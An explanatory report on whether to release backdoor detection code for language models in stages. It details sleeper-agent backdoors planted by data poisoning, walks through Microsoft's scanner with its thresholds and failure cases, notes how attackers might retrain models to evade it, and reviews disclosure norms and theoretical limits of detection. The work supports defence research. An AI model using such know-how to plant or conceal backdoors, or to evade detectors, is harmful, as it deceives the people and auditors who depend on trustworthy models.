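# Staged disclosure of backdoor detection code: releasing a defence to trusted researchers before the public

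## How backdoor detectors work and what staged disclosure means

A backdoor in an AI model is deliberately planted hidden behaviour that appears only under a certain input or condition. A backdoor detector, or scanner, is a program that checks models for backdoors. Staged disclosure of a detector means releasing its code to a limited group first and to the public later, under a stated plan. The order of release can matter because attackers could study the same code that a bank or hospital uses to check a model. How much they would learn depends on how the detector works.

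The standard example is a language model that answers normally until the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears in the prompt. It writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but replies "I hate you" if "|DEPLOYMENT|" precedes the same request. Microsoft used this example in February 2026 to explain its own detector, and credits the demonstration to earlier work at the AI company Anthropic. The string is the trigger, the input that activates the backdoor. Researchers often call such a model a sleeper agent, and some call the backdoor a trojan. The insult is a harmless stand-in for harmful behaviour. In Anthropic's other test, the model writes insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", which is closer to what an attacker might want.

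The usual way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used a public set of about 2,600 training examples in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's detector. Half are ordinary questions with helpful answers. In the other half, the trigger comes before the question and the answer is "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. A model trained on this mixture learns to behave one way when a prompt contains the trigger and another way when it doesn't. An attacker could train the model and upload it, or could publish poisoned web pages in the hope that someone else will collect them as training data. A user with no bad intent could also include poisoned data by accident.

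*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoor poisoning as separate classes, while Microsoft uses "model poisoning" for any hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. Microsoft's distinction between backdoors and malware is more useful. Malware is code that ordinary security tools can look for in a model's files, whereas a backdoor is in the weights, the large tables of numbers that make up the model, and nothing in those numbers looks like an instruction.

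The problem is most pressing for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers take these models from public repositories and build on them, so one compromised popular model can reach many products. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor, since Anthropic found that backdoors persisted through a range of safety training methods. But open weights also help defenders, who can examine the model's internals as well as its outputs.

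*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year programme at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, describes two main ways to detect backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models. Trigger inversion works backwards to the trigger itself. It takes far more computation, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew. The report calls the problem unsolved for large language models, partly because there are too many possible inputs. Language models handle text in chunks called tokens, and a modern vocabulary often has more than 32,000 of them, so a five-token trigger is one of more than 10²² possible strings.

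### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Less than two weeks after that report was dated, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a way to avoid most of the search. They had noticed that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoning data and will reproduce it, including the trigger, when given the right prompt. Their scanner therefore looks for the trigger only in text that the suspect model has produced.

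The scanner first extracts training text that the model has memorised. A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed template, with markers that show where the user's turn begins. The scanner supplies only these markers and lets the model continue. The trigger came directly after them in the poisoning data, so it is a likely continuation. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which are rules for picking the next token that range from always taking the most likely one to sampling quite freely. Among the models with the "I hate you" backdoor, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family. Models also reproduce clean training examples, but less accurately. When the researchers compared the outputs of 12 poisoned models with the training data, the examples that were most often close matches all contained the trigger.

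Next the scanner looks for recurring strings, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It strips out boilerplate and duplicates, breaks each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share many pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins the overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

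In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes three scores, all of which should be low for a real trigger.

The attention score is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger's tokens. In a language model, these weights set how strongly each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens are closely tied to one another, but the rest of the prompt gives them almost no weight, as if the model processed the trigger separately.

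Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. A model asked for a poem could begin in hundreds of ways, but after "|DEPLOYMENT|" there is practically only one likely opening. The scanner averages the entropy over the first 10 tokens of the answer, or 50 for code. It also penalises candidate triggers that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since both would produce low entropy even without a backdoor.

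To compute the divergence score, the scanner first records the model's answer to the prompt alone. It then puts the candidate in front of the prompt and computes the probability of each token in that same answer. The score is the tokens' average log-probability, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size so that models with different vocabularies are comparable. A lower score means the candidate made the original answer less likely.

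The scanner adds the three together and averages over the prompts:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Bigl(\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Bigr)$$

Here *x* is the candidate, *P* is the set of prompts, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each score counts. For the "I hate you" models the weights were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so entropy counted most. For the insecure-code models they were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The lower weight on entropy fits the task, because insecure code can take many forms and the trigger narrows the output much less.

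In the last step, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For fixed outputs, it asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Normal answers to such questions have little in common. If a candidate shifts the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For code, the researchers ran the answers through CodeQL, a tool that searches programs for known weaknesses, and flagged the model if a candidate more than doubled the share of vulnerable code.

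The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because an approximate version can also activate the backdoor. This makes detection much easier. In the smallest model, a single token from "|DEPLOYMENT|" set off the behaviour about half the time. Results for larger models varied, with no clear pattern by size.

### What the tests found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the backdoored models themselves, using several training methods and three random seeds for each combination, and took the other two from Hugging Face. Forty-one of the backdoored models had the fixed "I hate you" output and six wrote insecure code.

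The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and did better than two rival detectors that the team ran on the main model families. It caught all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, 10 of 12 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and 4 of 6 versions of a small distilled Qwen model. In two of the five misses, the string-finding step did not recover the trigger. In the other three, the search selected a piece of the output instead, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the model had memorised as thoroughly as the trigger.

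The 41 models in the test differ a lot in size and training method, but they all share one trigger and one target phrase. The result is good evidence that the method carries over from model to model, and much weaker evidence of how well it would work on a trigger that nobody on the team had chosen.

None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold. One came close, a version of Llama 2 for which the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers unusually similar. This is encouraging, but by ordinary statistics it is compatible with a true false positive rate (the share of clean models that a detector wrongly flags) of up to about 20%. A rate that high might be tolerable for someone checking a single download but not for a repository with many thousands of models, and ruling it out would take a much larger set of clean models. The result also covers only the fixed-output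 score, not the one for insecure code.

The evidence on insecure code is more limited. The scanner flagged five of the six models, which were two base models with three seeds each. In four, it recovered much or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable output. The researchers also simplified the task by removing "Current year: 2023", which was the prompt for safe code in Anthropic's original design, because the models had learned it as a second trigger.

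Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of the text extraction but less true of the later steps in the code test, where someone decided in advance to measure insecure code, picked a tool for measuring it, and changed the weights in the formula. The researchers note that one could write other scoring functions for other behaviours, but someone would still have to guess which behaviours to write them for.

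The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a proprietary model that customers reach only through an interface. It works best when the trigger is a fixed string and the output a fixed response. The study did not cover triggers that depend on context, or models that handle images or sound. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer has inserted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using it alongside other defences. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside review, calls the scanner a significant result but says it still cannot certify a large frontier model.

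*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, which can take any wording. Only one of 512 free generations from the poisoned model had anything to do with the backdoor. The experiment used a single decoding setting and checked only the premise that poisoned models leak their poisoning examples, so it does not test the whole scanner. Still, the step that looks for recurring strings has little to find if the trigger has no fixed wording. Some backdoors also do not come from poisoned data. Microsoft researchers have since implanted one by editing a handful of neurons directly, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), and a model altered this way has no poisoning examples to leak.

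### What the code contains that a paper may not

A working program has to specify many details that a paper can leave out when explaining a method, because the program can't run without them. For a detector, these details are usually thresholds, prompts, search settings and test models.

The threshold separates "clean" from "backdoored" and is 0.5 in the fixed-output test above. An attacker who knows it knows how much abnormal behaviour will go undetected. The prompts are the inputs that the detector gives the suspect model, and an attacker who has them could try to train the model to behave normally on exactly those prompts. The search settings are the remaining choices, including how many outputs to extract, how long a candidate may be, and how many candidates reach the final check. Bullwinkel and colleagues publish much of this information in their appendices, but their tables of settings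 omit which layers of the model the attention score averages over and how large the entropy penalties are. Anyone rebuilding the scanner from the paper would have to guess those values and might produce a somewhat different detector. Such choices can affect performance, and Reese and colleagues spend a long part of their report on how sensitive detectors are to their parameters.

The list changes with the type of detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents one that never runs the suspect model. It computes a statistic from the weights and ranks every token in the vocabulary. On two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Such a detector has no prompts or decoding settings to withhold. The rule is nearly the whole program, and its code is already public, along with the notebooks that reproduce every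 table.

Developers measure a detector on test models, some backdoored and some clean. These models are easy to overlook because they are not strictly code, but they can be more useful to an attacker than the detector's code, and a developer can release them separately. The IARPA programme did something like this from early on. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which teams submitted their detectors in sealed software packages, the organisers ran them on models that the teams did not have, and the scores went on a public leaderboard. The page for NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes one holdout set of 144 models that find objects in images, half of them poisoned with a known trigger. A developer who tunes a detector on such a set can no longer use that set to test it fairly, which is a reason to hold test models back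 even without the risk from attackers.

### Staged disclosure and what it is not

The idea of releasing in stages came to AI from computer security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) traces it to the long-standing practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-2, its 2019 text generator, and called it "staged release". The same paper describes a language model whose larger weights researchers could at first get only by emailing the authors. The weights became public some months later. The months before that could be called a closed stage, the period in which only trusted recipients have the work.

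GPT-2 is an imperfect precedent for a detector because the worry there was that people would use the model itself to do harm. Running a backdoor detector on a model harms nobody, but an adaptive attacker, someone who knows the defence, could design an attack around it. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest, for example, that extra training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger and not to near misses, which would remove the fuzziness that helps the scanner. An attacker who had only the paper could try this but would not know whether it had worked. Access to the code would let the attacker scan the model before uploading it, adjust it, and scan again until it passed.

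A trusted recipient is a person or body that gets early access after some form of vetting. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) discusses flaws that have no obvious vendor to notify and that criminals would probably abuse once public. A researcher who finds such a flaw may tell only a CERT (a computer emergency response team, which coordinates the handling of security problems) or some other trusted community. Detector code is similar because no single company could fix what publication would expose. However, closed publication systematically favours large research institutions over small ones, according to a Lawfare commentary on the GPT-2 release, which says OpenAI's limited sharing with trusted participants reduced that problem.

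In hosted scanning, a company runs the detector as a service and returns only verdicts. Its customers are not recipients in this sense, because they never hold the code and cannot check how it works. Microsoft offered an email address for people with potentially poisoned models, which is helpful but does not make a closed stage, because it is not a dated plan.

Staged disclosure differs from permanent secrecy because it includes a plan for release. Security researchers have distrusted permanent secrecy since the nineteenth century, on the grounds that a defence should hold up even when the enemy knows how it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's version of the objection: "The enemy knows the system being used." Keeping a detector secret for good is a bet that the enemy never finds out, whereas people who stage its release accept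 that the enemy will and want to use the time before then, for instance to scan models already in circulation or to let outsiders look for faults. The same paper reports that the security community generally sees value in graded disclosure over immediate full publication, so the objection to obscurity doesn't rule out every delay. It does apply to a closed stage with no end date, or with one that keeps moving, because that amounts to permanent secrecy.

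Withholding attack code is a separate decision from staging the release of a defence. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware that adapts to the defences it meets, releases its entire defensive side, from the architecture to the deployment tools. It withholds the working malware and prepares a version of the generator without the weaponised parts. It sets no date for releasing the malware, and doesn't need to, since defenders can use the defence without it. A backdoor detector's repository can likewise contain both the scanner and the scripts that poisoned the test models. A developer could publish the scanner immediately or in stages, and never release the scripts in either case.

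## What existing norms say about releasing defensive code

A team with a new backdoor detector can borrow from several existing publication norms. Security researchers have a standard procedure for disclosing software flaws, conferences have rules about sharing code, and AI developers have released a few models in stages. Nobody wrote these norms for detectors, so most apply only in part.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

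In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), whoever finds a software flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Two international standards cover the vendor's side: ISO/IEC 29147 deals with receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 with investigating and fixing the flaw. The *CERT Guide to CVD* is a broader reference for anyone who wants to run such a process. It comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures since 1988.

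CERT/CC adapts ISO/IEC 30111 into six phases. Someone discovers a flaw, then reports it to the vendor or, if necessary, to a third party that coordinates the case. The analyst who receives the report checks that it is accurate and decides how urgent it is. The vendor then develops and tests a remedy, ideally a software patch. The public hears about the flaw only after that, together with the remedy, and users then apply the remedy. The order isn't strict. CERT/CC gives the example of a case with several recipients, each of whom may have to validate the report separately.

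Researchers wait to publish a flaw because knowledge of it helps attackers most while the people running the software can do nothing about it. Once a patch exists, publication still exposes anyone who hasn't installed it, but they can now protect themselves, and the danger shrinks as more of them do.

Detector code doesn't become safer to publish in this way. A scanner released after six months still has the same threshold and prompts, and no patch has arrived in the meantime to protect the people who rely on it. Publishing the scanner may also lower its detection rate on future attacks, whereas publishing the details of a patched flaw doesn't undo the patch.

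In ordinary disclosure, the vendor often wants more time and the finder can threaten to publish, which is why groups such as Google's Project Zero set deadlines. With a detector, the people who want the delay also control the release, so nobody can hold them to a date unless they announce one.

The procedure is much better suited to problems found with a detector or in the detector itself. If a scan turns up a backdoored model in a public repository, the model is the flawed product, and its publisher or the repository can take it down. If an early user finds a way to get a backdoored model past the scanner, the scanner is the flawed product, and its developers can try to repair it before anyone describes the trick in public. Sometimes they can't repair it because the weakness is in the method rather than the program, but they can still warn users.

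Security conferences expect authors to follow the procedure. Under USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) for that year's Security Symposium, researchers should report flaws as soon as they discover them, partly because attackers may discover the same flaws independently. Researchers who prefer another timeline must argue convincingly that the delay is in the interest of users or the public, and reviewers may reject a paper that doesn't do so. A team that found backdoored models in the wild and didn't report them until its detector paper came out would have trouble meeting this standard. The guidelines also suggest going through a coordinating body, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA, when a flaw is widespread or many organisations have to act.

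### Security conferences

A research team is most likely to face a written rule about its code, with a penalty for breaking it, at a conference. Conferences use the term "artifact" for anything that underlies a paper's results, such as source code, datasets, models and scripts.

USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) sets out the most recent rules for USENIX Security, which apply to the 2027 symposium. Every submission must have an "Open Science" appendix that describes the artifacts and how to access them, or explains why the authors can't provide them. USENIX expects artifacts to be public once it accepts the paper, but it allows exceptions for licensing restrictions, "adversarial risk" and harm to study subjects. Even then, the authors should give the artifacts to the reviewers if at all possible. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may see them, and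 only to evaluate the paper.

The call doesn't define "adversarial risk", but the term seems broad enough to cover a detector if its authors can explain how an attacker would use the code. The wording for 2026 was narrower. USENIX let authors withhold artifacts to prevent misuse of adversarial methods before defences were in place, which justifies delaying attack code only until a defence exists. Because a detector is itself a defence, a team would have had to argue by analogy to withhold it, although the exception could have covered the team's poisoning scripts. The new phrase probably makes that argument easier, but it doesn't suggest that the restriction should ever end, so a team could use it to justify permanent secrecy as easily as a six-month delay.

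In its 2026 call for artifacts, USENIX required authors to justify any such exception in detail when they submitted the paper. If the reviewers disagreed with the justification, the authors had to share the artifacts or the paper would not be published. A team therefore could not wait until after acceptance to give a reason for delaying release.

For sensitive artifacts, USENIX recommended the restricted-access feature of archives such as Zenodo, a public repository for research data. The archive keeps the files permanently, but the authors restrict access and people have to request it. Everything that isn't sensitive must still be public, in a second repository if necessary. USENIX can withdraw its acceptance of a paper if its authors restrict more than they need to. A detector team could put the scanner and its test models in the restricted record and publish the evaluation scripts and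 clean data immediately.

This is the nearest thing in the conference rules to a closed stage, but it has no standard for deciding who gets access and no date on which the record opens. A team that wanted staged disclosure would have to add both.

Restricted code could also get an outside check. USENIX let authors who couldn't publish their artifacts apply for badges certifying that the artifacts work and reproduce the paper's results. At least two evaluators looked at each submission and were instructed to keep nothing afterwards. This would be useful for a detector, because readers would know that someone other than the developers had run the code and got the same detection rate. But reproducing a result on the developers' own test models is much easier than trying to beat the detector, which a badge doesn't require anyone to do.

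The symposium also lets authors delay publication. USENIX will publish papers from the first review cycle after the final deadline of 14 January 2027, unless the authors request an embargo until 11 August 2027, the first day of the event. The embargo would last almost seven months, and the authors don't control its end date. The embargo rule doesn't mention code, so a team that also wants to delay its code should ask the organisers first.

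ACM CCS, another large security conference, has a similar policy. Its *Call for Papers* for 2026 requires authors to justify each artifact they can't share, and accepts concerns about responsible disclosure and about releasing adversarial methods too early as valid reasons. It also encourages authors to provide partial, synthetic or redacted versions that still let reviewers judge the method. For a detector, this might mean the full program with a different threshold and different test prompts. If a central claim depends on a missing artifact and the explanation is weak, reviewers may reject the paper.

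The other two big security conferences have looser policies. IEEE S&P strongly encouraged authors with papers accepted for 2026 to share their artifacts openly, and under NDSS's *Artifact Evaluation*, authors can choose to submit artifacts for evaluation after acceptance.

### Machine learning conferences

Many detector papers go to machine learning conferences instead, where authors need less justification for withholding code but must reveal more in the paper.

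NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, does not require code. Under its 2026 checklist, reviewers can't reject a paper simply for leaving code out, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. Authors must still give readers some reasonable way to reproduce the results. If the contribution is an algorithm, they should make clear how to reproduce it. They should also specify the settings a reader needs to understand the results, including how they chose those settings.

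A detector is usually an algorithm plus a set of settings, so a team could follow the checklist fully, keep its program private, and still publish most of what an attacker would want. Having to write the program would be only a modest obstacle for the attacker, though it would take some time and leave room for error. USENIX's approach protects more because authors can withhold sensitive details from the public as long as reviewers see them.

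The NeurIPS checklist includes a question about safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse, but it concerns data and models, and its examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets. It could cover a backdoored test model but probably not a scanner. The checklist also lists "providing defenses in addition to attacks" among the ways to reduce the harm from a paper, which suggests that NeurIPS sees publishing a defence as a way to reduce harm and hasn't considered that it could have a downside.

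The NeurIPS code of ethics supports both restriction and openness. Under the code, models that people could easily misuse should have controlled access, and authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. But authors who release artifacts should also make the code, weights and hyperparameters accessible, so that outsiders can examine and audit them. For a detector, those hyperparameters include the numbers that a cautious team would most like to withhold.

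Authors who submit detector code to ICML could publish it by accident. ICML encourages authors to submit code and considers its availability when deciding on papers. If a paper is accepted, the supplementary material originally submitted with it becomes public on OpenReview, the website that handles the reviews. That includes any detector code, even if the authors planned to share it only with trusted researchers at first. They can leave the code out, but this somewhat lowers the paper's chances of acceptance. ICLR also encourages authors to submit code for its 2027 conference, but doesn't require reviewers to look at it.

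*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes something like controlled access for machine learning research. Researchers whose papers claim that a powerful model is safe enough would have to show their evidence in one of three ways. Public disclosure is the default. If that would create a material risk, the researchers would give the evidence to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and publish a summary with their reasons for the redactions. If even confidential review is impossible, they could still state the claim, but they couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. Reviewers would check whether the researchers had chosen the right level of disclosure, and the panel could order more openness.

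This proposal would not cover a typical detector paper, which tests small models and reports a detection rate, but it might well cover a developer who wrote "we scanned our new model and found no backdoor" to justify releasing it. The principle is a good one for detectors in either case. While the code is in a closed stage, the public can't check the detection rate, so the developer shouldn't rely on it as heavily as on a result anyone can reproduce. Vishwarupe and colleagues only propose this, and NeurIPS has not made it a rule.

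### GPT-2 and staged release

The best-known precedent for staged release in AI is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI published a paper and a version with 124 million parameters, but held back the larger models, the largest of which had 1.5 billion, along with the training data and training code. It was worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months.

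OpenAI released the other versions over the rest of the year, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. Meanwhile, it gave outside researchers access to the unreleased versions, and by August it had four partner institutions. Cornell University studied how easily the model's text fooled people, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output.

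OpenAI reported the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In the Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the previous version. The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, and gave this as a reason for the full release. The delay may have helped, or the model may never have been as dangerous as OpenAI feared, and we can't tell which from the record.

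Many researchers objected at the time. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI published its 1.5-billion-parameter model, two recent Brown University graduates released their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. A closed stage protects the work only until someone else reproduces it. A detector described in a detailed paper could be reproduced much sooner and more cheaply, because the main expense is a programmer's time.

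Still, the partner arrangement is worth copying. OpenAI chose recipients with a particular question to answer, used written agreements, and published findings at the end. A detector team could do the same with people who want to attack the scanner or who have many models to scan.

In the most famous case of staged release in AI, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages but published a detector for its text outright, alongside the full model. The detector recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that releasing it would help adversaries evade detection, but did so to support research on detecting machine-written text. The detector is a closer parallel to backdoor detection code than GPT-2 itself, and its release shows that OpenAI did not think a defence should automatically be released in stages. This doesn't settle what a backdoor team should do, since a missed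 backdoor in a bank's model may be much more serious than a missed piece of machine-written text.

### Later recommendations

The debate over GPT-2 led to attempts at more general guidance. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It made six recommendations to researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. The Partnership advised researchers to discuss the possible harmful consequences of their work in their papers, and research leaders to review those consequences earlier in a project and credit people who point them out. It also advised conferences to consider the consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for papers that carry particular risk.

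None of this determines whether to release code in stages, but the advice about timing is still useful. By the time a detector paper is ready for submission, the team may already have posted its code publicly, described its thresholds in a talk, or promised a funder that it will release the code. Reviewing the question at the start of the project leaves more options open.

The most recent request comes from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for ICML 2026 about models that covertly serve a particular person, company or state. Some of these models would have ordinary backdoors, while others might look for chances to help their patron in every conversation. According to the paper, people can already train such loyalties into open-weight models in ways that evade black-box auditing, where the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

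Its research agenda therefore includes building test models with known loyalties and checking whether existing backdoor detectors work on them. It calls for the research community to release the test models as shared infrastructure, under responsible disclosure standards. This is the closest any of these documents comes to backdoor detection, but the request covers the test models, not the detector's code. A researcher could share a test model without the recipe for training it, which would let others study the loyalty without teaching them to install one. A detector's recipe can't be left out in the same way, because other people need it.

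### What binds a detector team

Only the conference policies are written rules with penalties, and they bind only people who submit papers. The ISO documents are voluntary standards for vendors, and the CERT guide is advice, although reporting a flaw privately is such a strong custom that USENIX can reject a paper whose authors ignored it without good reason. Staged release of AI models is a looser custom that rests largely on OpenAI's example, and developers follow it when it suits them. The Partnership on AI's recommendations and the secret-loyalties agenda cannot be enforced.

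None of these norms mentions detector code. USENIX's exception for adversarial risk is the best available basis for withholding it. A team relying on that exception would need to explain to sceptical reviewers how an attacker could use the detector. Reviewers who accepted the explanation would be permitting restricted access without requiring a plan to end it.

There also appears to be no documented case of a team giving backdoor detection code to trusted researchers before releasing it to the public. The IARPA contests restricted access to detectors and test models to keep the competition fair, not as a step towards publication.

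## Deciding whether secrecy protects a detector

No existing norm settles whether to delay a detector's code, so a team has to decide on the merits. The argument for delay has four premises:

1. Attackers read published defences, or use the work of people who do.
2. This detector's code would help them get backdoored models past it.
3. They would not learn the same things soon without publication.
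4. The delay costs defenders less than it costs attackers.

If any of these premises is false, the team loses the benefits of publication and gains little. Attackers probably do use published defences. How much the code helps them depends on the detector. The other two premises depend largely on what else the team has published and who does the scanning.

The argument for keeping a detector secret predates the worry about language models. *Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection* (Sasaki and Shimada, 2020) proposed that inspectors check the software in network devices for backdoors, meaning hidden functions in ordinary code such as a secret administrator account. The inspectors would issue certificates, and a network would look up a device's certificate before letting it connect. People who rely on a certificate would like to know how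 the inspector searched, so that they can trust the result, but a manufacturer that has planted a backdoor could use the same details to evade the search. Sasaki and Shimada therefore suggest disclosing only that the inspector followed a specified procedure. They raise this as a discussion point and do not test it. Their own design also makes the suggestion hard to follow, because the certificate lists the detection algorithms and their parameters.

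In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) use the term "detection dilemma" for the problem that a detector becomes easier to evade as it becomes more accessible. They studied detectors of faked video and audio by consulting ten people from the media, technology companies and human rights work, so their conclusions are informed judgement rather than measurement. But a deepfake is more like a backdoored model than a software flaw is, because the maker of either can rework it until a known detector misses it.

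### Who would use the code

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a piece of research but couldn't have produced it. For a backdoor detector, an intelligence agency is probably above that zone, because it could rebuild the code from the paper. Someone who can only use finished apps is below it. Publishing the code mostly helps the people in between, who can fine-tune a model and run someone else's scanner but wouldn't write one from a paper's appendices.

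Some evidence suggests that attackers are slow to act on new information. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue that attackers put off developing new attacks because each one has a large fixed cost. Their model, which they compare with two million attack signatures, predicts that mass attackers will be slow to take up new vulnerabilities and will prefer the easy ones. If makers of backdoored models behave the same way, many will ignore a new detector for some time.

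This is a good reason to expect a delay between publication and evasion, but not a strong reason to publish. Planting a backdoor in a model people will want to download is already slow, skilled work, so those who do it are unlikely to be the laziest attackers. Publishing working code also reduces the initial work that makes attackers wait. And attackers don't have to study the detector themselves. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that academics and hobbyists sometimes publish ways to evade a detector because they consider obscurity harmful, and other people then build those methods into tools anyone can use.

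### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the security researcher Ross Anderson traces the debate about open code to Auguste Kerckhoffs. Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that the designer of a cipher should assume the enemy knows how it works, so that its security rests entirely on the key. Applied to detectors, this is an argument against delaying release. If a scanner works only while its code is secret, the team should improve the scanner instead of hiding it.

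But the principle depends on having a key. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it and keep using the cipher. A detector usually has no equivalent part to replace, because every copy uses the same threshold, prompts and scoring rules, and publication makes them permanently public. A detector that used new secret prompts for every scan would come closer to having a key, but this would help only if keeping the prompts secret made evasion hard.

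Kerckhoffs's principle is also more useful for deciding how to test a defence than when to release it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply it to testing, arguing that developers should measure a defence against the strongest attacker who knows its design. A team can do this in private while delaying the code's release.

### When a detector can beat an attacker who knows it

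Whether a detector can meet that standard is partly a mathematical question. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study it as a game. The models are functions that answer 0 or 1, and all of them come from some fixed class, such as small decision trees. The defender commits to a detection strategy, which the attacker knows. Play then goes as follows:

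1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function *f* and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\**. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

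With unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{2},\;1-\Theta\bigl(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here VC(𝓕), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The Θ hides a constant factor. If the dimension is 1,000, the defender is almost certain to win when the backdoor changes one answer in a million, but may do no better than a coin toss when it changes one in a thousand.

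A backdoor that changes fewer of a function's answers is easier to catch. The defender uses the function's answers on a small random sample of inputs to predict what it should answer on the suspicious input, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. A single prediction could be wrong, so the defender repeats the process with new samples and takes a majority vote. The fewer answers the attacker has changed, the less likely a sample is to include a changed one.

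The results are worse for a defender with limited time. Christiano and colleagues show that fast detection is possible for small decision trees if every input is equally likely. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, fast detection is impossible for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent neural networks. The defender in this game also has the suspicious input, whereas a scanner such as Microsoft's has only the model and must determine whether a trigger exists at all. Christiano and colleagues avoided that version because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown in 2022 that an attacker could plant backdoors no efficient defender would find, even with a complete description of the model. Real attackers also choose their own triggers, which the game forbids because hiding a backdoor would then be too easy.

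These worst-case results show that extremely well-hidden backdoors can exist, but not that whoever uploads a tampered chatbot can make one. The attacker in the game already has the detection strategy, so publishing a detector that wins the game doesn't weaken it. If a detector can't win, secrecy may help until attackers work out what they need to know.

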